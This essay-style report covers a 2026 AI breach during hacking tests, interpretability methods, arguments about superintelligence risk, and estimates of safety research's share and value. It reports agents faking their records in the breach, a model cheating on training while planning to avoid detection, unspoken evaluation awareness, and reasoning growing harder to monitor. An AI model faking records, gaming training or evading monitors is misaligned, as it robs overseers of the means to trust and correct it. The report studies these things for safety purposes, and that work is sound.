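- OpenAI locked away the research model and paused one stage of training for its newest models. In late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
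- Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also halted training for a time, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary.
- AISI changed its testing rules, as MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports, and Irregular says it has fixed the known problems on its side.
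- In the US Senate, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.
- By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to Euronews. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies before the end of the month.

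OpenAI also built a new test of how often its models try to compromise the systems around them, whereas ExploitGym and AISI's ranges measure whether models are able to. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, the rate of attempts fell more than a hundredfold. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once still has to worry about very rare behaviour, since it took only one agent to start the message board.

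There is therefore a good case that the breach was a useful warning. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic had found and disclosed previously unknown break-ins, and developers had begun to treat their own tests as a source of danger. It is less certain that the lessons will last. Most of the changes are voluntary, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. Set-up mistakes have also continued, as when AISI misconfigured its Zero Energy range in November, three months after changing its rules, although this only gave the models a head start inside the simulation. Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded that better testing would not be enough, and Amodei used the incident to argue for slowing AI development.

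The Commission's inquiries could make some of the voluntary changes mandatory. Since August it has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers tests like these. If they are right, the Act, like the companies' own procedures, applies fully only once a model is on the market.

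## Interpretability: trying to understand models from the inside

Investigators of the July breach worked almost entirely from the agents' written records, some of which the agents had faked. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's and OpenAI's long reports on the breach and found that neither mentions the models' internal activity. As far as the reports show, nobody examined it. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers no longer had access to the research model behind most of the attack, so nobody could examine that model afterwards.

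Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If it worked well, assessors could inspect a model for dangerous tendencies before release instead of waiting for them to appear in its behaviour. Researchers have made progress since 2025, but they are much better at explaining particular behaviours than at ruling out bad ones.

### Why behaviour may not be enough

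Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so if a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, somebody wrote that function. Developers train a neural network instead. They choose its general structure and its data, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the results improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener decides roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Because nobody designed the mechanisms inside the model, nobody can look up what it will do in a situation that testers never tried.

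Testers can try many situations, but this works worst for detecting deception. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is unreliable.

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, adds to the problem. Models sometimes write this suspicion in their reasoning, where testers can count it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried to measure the suspicions that models do not write down, using a method that turns internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the method found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, it found them on 26% of problems. In real conversations with users who had let Anthropic use their data,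 the figure was below 1%.

These numbers show that a test can put a model into a state that seldom occurs in ordinary use, so a good test result may be weaker evidence about ordinary use than it seems. They don't show whether Claude behaved better because it suspected a test. To find that out, researchers would have to suppress the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changed.

Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to how models think. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the breach relies on written reasoning, so it may catch less as models improve.

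### From internal activity to a named feature

A model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network changes that list. Researchers can record the list, which they call an activation, at any layer.

An activation is hard to read because models store more concepts than they have neurons. A single neuron may respond to many unrelated words and ideas, so looking at neurons one at a time explains little. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

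$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here $h$ is the activation, each $d$ is a fixed pattern of numbers called a feature, and each $f$ measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one token, nearly all the $f$ values are zero. To name a feature, researchers or another AI model read the passages in which it is strongest and look for what the passages have in common. One feature Amodei mentions responds to "genres of music that express discontent".

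A feature's name is a guess until researchers change the feature and observe what happens. They can add its pattern to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model is running. If they have named a refusal feature correctly, subtracting it should make the model refuse less.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, carried out such a check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, the model still gave answers rather than openly refusing, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve.

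Goel and colleagues traced the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When the researchers weakened the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% | 129 |
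| With a statement of harmful intent | 48.1% | 62 |
| With the statement, refusal feature turned down | 93% | 120 |

Turning down a refusal feature recovered 58 of the 67 lost answers, which would have been very unlikely if the model had lost the information altogether. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers, though the other nine remain unexplained.

Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They chose the behaviour because it was easy to trigger and measure. Deception in the middle of a long programming job is not easy to trigger or measure, and researchers must find the moment it happens before they can study it.

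### Turning activity into sentences

Researchers still have to interpret a great deal when they use a dictionary of features, whereas the method behind the evaluation awareness figures describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with three copies of the same model. They leave one unchanged and record its activations. They train a second, the verbaliser, to describe an activation in words, and a third, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from those words alone.

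Nobody knows what an activation "really" means, so the researchers cannot mark the descriptions right or wrong. They reward a description if the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the original numbers. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The rest is missing from the text, and it could include something important.

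The researchers tested the method on a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually completes the couplet with "rabbit", and the description showed this plan before the second line began. They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

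Descriptions can also be false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. Researchers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check for an invented thought this way. Instead, they look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true, and try to confirm them by other means. To test their measurement of evaluation awareness, they rewrote test scenarios to look more realistic, and the measured rate fell as expected. This result supports the measurement, but the 16% figure could still be wrong.

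Even so, the method has found problems early enough to be useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated only the question into English. Anthropic began that investigation before it released Opus 4.6. It also found that Claude Mythos Preview, while cheating on a training task, was internally working out how to avoid detection. Unusually, assessors had a finding before the model's public release, but outsiders could not read about the method until May. By then, Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February.

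### The target for 2027

Amodei's essay clearly states the view that people can understand AI in time even though they cannot halt it. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

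The essay also contains a slower timetable. Amodei bet that a sophisticated and reliable scan would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would arrive at least three years after the AI. He wanted more researchers to work on interpretability and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years and let them use part of it for interpretability, though even two years would not close the gap.

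By then Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, researchers had found about 3% at most. They had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei expected there to be millions of circuits and said researchers had found only a small number, by hand.

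Later results made it easier to see what a model represents, but they do not give a complete account. Work from October 2025, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence that models can observe some of their own internal states. When researchers insert a concept into a model's activations, the model can sometimes report which concept it was. In 2026 Anthropic described a "workspace" inside Claude that holds thoughts that do not appear in its output. Researchers read it with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in the middle of the network affects what the model may write later. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a version of the lens that discards noisy measurements and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

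Two of the leading teams have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where they could measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

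Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey, it now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It wants to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies how training affects behaviour more generally. The team has already helped to investigate Anthropic's own hacking incidents and the one at AISI, so those inquiries could draw on evidence that the inquiry at OpenAI lacked.

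Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and that Anthropic bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

The amount of computation the text method requires is one reason for caution. As Anthropic explained in May, the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Describing every token of a million-token transcript would take hundreds of millions of tokens, and many transcripts from the July breach were even longer.

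The change of priorities makes sense when time is short, because a partial tool that is ready before the next model is more useful than a full explanation of the last one. But it also suggests that the 2027 target may not be met. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about threefold in six months and 32-fold in 18 months. If the tools take as long as the slow end of Lindsey's range, they will have to work on models very different from today's.

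### Three meanings of "understood"

"Understanding" a model can mean at least three things. It can mean explaining a mechanism, such as how a statement of harmful intent leads to wrong answers, or predicting what the model will do in a new situation. The most demanding meaning is bounding the worst case, which means showing that a certain harm will not happen or that its probability is below a stated limit.

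The published results suggest that interpretability can explain selected behaviours. Goel and colleagues found a feature that accounts for most of the errors they studied, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme about half the time. Both groups altered the supposed cause and measured the effect, which is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

There is less evidence that interpretability can predict what a model will do. Opus 4.6 answered one user in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, which might have prompted the switch. But the descriptions showed signs of Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, they found the language in the model's activity well before the model began to write in it. These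 predictions were successful, but they were about cases the researchers were already studying. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's team as writing that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working through long tasks in complicated environments. The July breach was an example of such behaviour.

An exercise by Anthropic shows that researchers cannot yet bound the worst case. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and then had an automated auditor look for the motive. Without the text method, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. With the method, it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, even without seeing the data that had implanted the motive, but still failed about six times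 out of seven.

Suppose that an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a hidden motive. The assessor runs an audit that detects such a motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5} \approx 46\%$$

To bring it down to 1%, the audit would have to detect hidden motives about 99% of the time. Repeating a weak audit would help if each attempt were independent, but attempts with the same tool would probably miss the same things. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy version of the problem, so the detection rate for a real hidden motive could be higher or lower.

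Nanda made the same point in a post that Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*. He was optimistic that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." Evidence of misalignment can be very useful, because it gives a company a reason to delay a release and engineers something to fix. But a company that wants to publish an open-weight model needs evidence that nothing is seriously wrong with it.

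### Irving's argument

Geoffrey Irving doubts that such evidence will arrive before people need it. He was chief scientist at AISI and now holds that post at Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim that the number is precise. It reflects how many fundamental disputes remain unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants people to act while they still disagree, and calls for a pause.

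In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving explained why he expects the disputes to last. Developers can correct today's models because people can still judge most of what the models do. As models pass human ability, people will increasingly need AI to supervise the training of AI. Irving expects a "phase shift" at that point. All the evidence so far comes from before that shift, and models that behave well before it may not behave well afterwards.

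Irving has seen a small version of this. Around 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team then taught it poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The interviewer objected that a more capable model might not make that mistake. Irving agrees that generalisation may improve with capability but thinks companies rely on this too much.

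Another of his examples is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Researchers at OpenAI tried it with people arguing about physics problems. They fixed several flaws in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater suspected an error but could not find it, and the judge then had no good reason to reject the argument. Irving says nobody has a good solution. He also says current AI models lose accuracy after only a few rounds, so experiments with them cannot show how a much stronger model would argue.

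Irving's disagreement with Amodei supports his view that such disputes end slowly. In 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI, they discussed whether a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well as it became more capable. Amodei thought it would. Irving still disagrees seven or eight years later, though models have improved enormously.

The best reply is that today's models provide evidence that earlier ones could not. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions, and he thought this was why some people found the arguments about these risks compelling and others found them laughable. After the July breach, fifteen months later, part of that dispute was about observed events rather than theory. Researchers also could not have measured unspoken evaluation awareness in models too weak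 to recognise a test, and the text method needs a model that can describe activations in words.

Companies follow this approach when they do safety research on their newest models, which are the closest available to future ones. Irving accepts that this gives some evidence. The debate experiments also count partly against his view, because they exposed a serious obstacle years before anyone had a superhuman model. Resolution itself plans to use small experiments to reproduce such obstacles, along with mathematical models of how stronger systems might behave.

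The reply is stronger if AI passes human ability gradually. If each model resembles the one before, researchers can make predictions about the next model, check them when it arrives and learn how far to trust their methods. If the change is sharp, a long run of correct predictions could end just when an error matters most, and no experiment on earlier models could rule that out. Irving is therefore probably right that the dispute about superintelligence will not be settled in time. Many decisions, such as whether to monitor agents during a hacking test, do not depend on that dispute, but a company deciding whether to train a model that surpasses its own researchers has to take a side in it.

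## How much safety research runs alongside the race

Companies that train stronger models also employ people to make them safer. Supporters of continued development can therefore answer the worry that assessment can't keep up by arguing that safety research advances alongside capability and would suffer if the models stopped improving. This is their best reply, but it depends partly on how much safety research there is. Published estimates of its share range from about 2% to more than 12%, largely because their definitions of "safety" differ.

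### Protective technology first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But governments and funders can influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom argued for what he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new ways to make pathogens.

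On this view, the timing of safety research matters more than its budget. A company could spend 5% of its resources on safety and still be safe enough if that 5% produced each protection before anyone needed it.

Much of this research, including work on evaluation awareness, needs advanced models to study. Researchers also need capable models as tools. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a talk by Atticus Geiger of the interpretability company Goodfire. Geiger wants an encyclopedia-style entry for each concept inside a model, including evidence of what it causes the model to do. Writing the entries by hand is far too slow, so Geiger expects AI research agents to make the project practical. A halt would leave safety researchers with only the models they already have to study and use as tools.

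Companies also have some reason to compete on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index that grades them on it. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

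This competition doesn't reliably raise standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. A company can come first in such a ranking by weakening its commitments less than its rivals. The planned standards body would have no government oversight, so its members could presumably relax its standards too.

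### Counting people, papers and chips

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work. Its author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The author guessed each organisation's headcount intuitively after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and publications. Counting only teams that worked full-time on safety gave 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author kept revising old figures upwards, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low.

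Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how the companies divide their staff. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, thirteen times as many as in the 2025 analysis. Hiring between the two counts can probably explain only a little of the difference. Olson did not define "safety", so the 200 may include people who write policy or deal with abusive users.

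Counts of papers vary too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. The share classified as AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences. The definition was fairly narrow, with separate categories for truthfulness, reliability and fairness. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader category, "safety and reliability", which included 1,178 (12.5%) of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. An older count by Georgetown University found about 2% for all AI research between 2017 and 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

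*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that this year's AI investment is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which would be around half a trillion dollars. If each of the 1,100 safety workers in the 2025 analysis cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $550 million, or roughly 0.1% of that investment. This comparison is crude because most of the investment pays for buildings and chips, many of which serve customers, and some of the chips also run safety experiments.

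Companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a leading company uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are illustrative and do not come from any company's records.

| Source | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Teams working on it full-time | About 600 technical and 500 other staff worldwide |
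| *Safety's rounding error*, on Olson's estimate | Full-time safety roles, undefined | 3.4% of staff at four companies |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier risks and misalignment | 8.3% of conference papers in 2026 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability | 12.5% of generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 |
| DailyAI, on Georgetown's count | Topics related to AI safety | About 2% of AI papers, 2017 to 2022 |
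| Gan | Alignment, interpretability and testing | 5% of computing power, assumed |

Much of the variation comes from borderline work, such as reducing how often a chatbot invents facts. Strauss and colleagues would probably include this work as reliability, while the conference count puts it in a separate category. The 2025 analysis would include a researcher doing this work only if they belonged to a dedicated safety team.

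People also divide by different totals. Olson's 11,000 staff presumably include salespeople and lawyers. If half of them did no research, the same 373 people would make up 6.8% of the remaining 5,500.

Whether safety research seems to be catching up with capability research depends on the measure. Safety's share of conference papers grew about 25-fold in seven years, which suggests that it is. But the 2025 analysis found that the number of technical safety staff was growing by 21% a year, while a commenter estimated 30% to 40% for capability researchers. If safety staff grew by 21% a year and capability staff by 35% for three years, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would fall by more than a quarter.

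These trends are compatible because most of the new safety papers come from people outside the dedicated organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder tracked in the conference count, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Many academics now seem to study how language models fail without thinking of themselves as safety researchers. This supports the idea that better models attract more safety research, although a paper count gives minor and major results the same weight.

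A comparison of the companies' own publications has similar problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) found that the share of safety work was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But a language model judged each publication by its title alone, and the sample included only 86 publications from Anthropic and 59 from OpenAI. The author acknowledges that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company started writing more about its products.

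These figures measure the effort put into safety research, but the dispute is about its results. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told the Seoul workshop that the field had almost no way to tell whether safety work was keeping pace with capabilities. He asked the researchers there to develop ways to measure this.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company promised this research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

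Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its quarterly budgets were far smaller, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

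Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

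The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. The computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, a fifth of its July 2023 supply would be about 6% of the total after one year and 0.6% after three. A promise to give safety a share of whatever computing power OpenAI had at the time would not shrink like this.

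In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. It folded the team's work into its broader research, as Goldman (2024) wrote in Fortune, citing Bloomberg. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Supporters of parallel research also recommend this. But OpenAI had created Superalignment to prepare for AI that people could no longer judge for themselves, and Geoffrey Irving argues that tests of current models may reveal little about that.

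OpenAI has since brought safety and capability research closer together. In July 2026 it placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such merger in less than two years.

The arrangement could help safety researchers, who may learn about new models earlier and get access to them more easily. But when chips are short, the person who argues for safety's share is also responsible for the rest of the research. Kahn's sources thought that when Superalignment lost Sutskever, it lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. OpenAI may well employ more safety staff now than it did then, but the amount of safety research done alongside capability research still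 depends on budget decisions that managers can reverse every quarter, even after a public promise.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Some safety research also speeds up the development it is supposed to make safe. The usual example is training with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety work. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race.

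In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. When a company presents ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, they call it "safetywashing". They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using principal component analysis to find the weights that best separate the models.

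Next they ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. The standard formula for this correlation, when no models tie, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, while a value near 0 means that capability tells you little about the safety result.

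Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of around 0.8 with general capability, and the correlation was about as high for a test of ethical judgement. A company could therefore improve these scores just by training a more capable model. Some other benchmarks correlated only weakly with capability. The correlation was strongly negative for a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, because more capable models have more of this knowledge and are rated less safe for having it.

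When scores on a truthfulness benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a better score is poor evidence of extra safety work. The correlation doesn't prove that safety research raises capability, or that truthfulness is unimportant for safety. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers focus on properties that do not improve with general capability.

Talks at the Seoul workshop in July 2026 suggest that such properties still exist. Stephan Rabanser, of Princeton, measured the reliability of AI agents in terms of consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. It had barely changed over recent model generations, while accuracy had risen steadily. Changyi Li, of Fudan University, reported that more capable models refuse obviously harmful requests more reliably but are also better at finding a loophole when a realistic task disguises the harm. A model can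 therefore look safer or more dangerous than its predecessor, depending on which of these behaviors a benchmark tests.

Some safety research adds almost nothing to capability. Stella Biderman, of the research group EleutherAI, worked with Oxford and AISI to filter material about biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then did far worse on a biosecurity benchmark, and teaching it the missing knowledge took more than ten times the effort needed to undo any other method. Filtering is a protective technology in Bostrom's sense, and it would work even for open-weight models, whose other safeguards users can remove. But Biderman estimates that it suits little besides knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

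Research with both effects can still be worthwhile. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argues that unreliability is one of the main obstacles to using AI in practice. A company that solves this problem will sell more, so it has a reason to try even if no law requires it. Gleave thinks progress has been slow because reliability is hard to measure and nobody knows what to spend money on to improve it, whereas capability improves predictably with more computing power and data. If he is right, a company with another billion dollars to spend will usually get a surer return from capability.

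The hardest methods to judge are those that make each model safer but also speed up development of the next one. Whether they help overall depends on how much protection they provide and how much sooner the next model arrives, and neither Ren's correlations nor the counts of papers measure that.

### What a month of safety research buys

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model around this missing quantity. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control.

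The hazard rate, $\lambda$, measures how likely the catastrophe is per month at a given moment, provided that it has not already occurred. If the hazards over the whole period add up to $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$, which lowers the hazard of the current model and all later ones:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

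Here $F$ is the capability of the best model and $\dot{F}$ is how fast that capability is growing. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having such a model in the world for a month, and $k(F)$ is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but the existing model stays dangerous.

The safety yield is the amount by which $S$ grows in a month when safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power. Gan's fitted value is 0.0861. Since $e^{-0.0861} \approx 0.917$, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Each month removes 8.3% of what remains, so after twelve months the fraction left is

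$$0.917^{12} \approx 0.35$$

Without rounding the monthly figure first, Gan gets 0.356.

Gan calculated the 8.3% yield from another group's risk estimates, not from observations of safety research. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that developing AI at full speed through this period carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. It estimated a risk of about 40% if outside assessors and regulators limited each company's risk. Gan treated the second scenario as a twelve-month pause at the beginning and calculated the yield needed to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The yield therefore can't be evidence that a pause would work, because it is based on a judgement about how well regulation would work.

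Applying Gan's formula for the same pause to other yields shows how much depends on the number:

| Yield | Later hazard removed each month | Hazard left after twelve months | Risk of catastrophe with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 100% | 76% |
| One tenth of Gan's value | 0.9% | 90% | 72% |
| Half | 4.2% | 60% | 57% |
| Gan's value | 8.3% | 36% | 40% |
| Double | 15.8% | 13% | 17% |

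All the rows start from a 75% risk at full speed. If the research accomplishes nothing, a one-year pause makes matters slightly worse, because people live with the existing model for longer. At double Gan's yield, the pause removes more than three quarters of the risk.

Giving safety research a larger share of computing power speeds up learning less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share. Raising that share from 5% to 20%, the proportion in OpenAI's pledge, would then make researchers learn 1.5 times as fast. After twelve months, 21% of the hazard would remain instead of 36%. Doubling the yield instead would leave 13%. Even with all of a company's computing power, safety researchers would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

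A regulator might want to cap the monthly hazard without delaying development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap without any safety knowledge. If the yield is below 57% of the fitted value, no rule can meet both limits. If it is at least 69%, the company can meet both by spending a year entirely on safety research, then developing its models on the original schedule a year late, with all its spare computing power used for safety. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, and would get nothing for the first two and a half years. The risk of catastrophe would be at most 8%.

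Gan also examines whether safety research should wait for better models. Even if a month of research at the end of the period is three times as productive as one at the beginning, the best time for a year-long pause is still the beginning, because what researchers learn early protects against every later model. Waiting helps only if early knowledge also loses value as models change. If it loses half its value over the period, the best time to start is the tenth month, but the risk is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for an immediate pause. A steeper rise in productivity would strengthen the case for waiting. Amodei believes that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but nobody has measured how much more that research now reduces the hazard.

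Nearly every important input to the model is a judgement. The AI Futures Project supplied the two risk figures, the length of the period at full speed (18 months) and the time a rival would need to catch up (one year). Gan chose the division of computing power and the diminishing returns as illustrations. The assumption that computing power doubles every six months is better supported, since the computing power used to train models has roughly followed that trend since the early 2010s.

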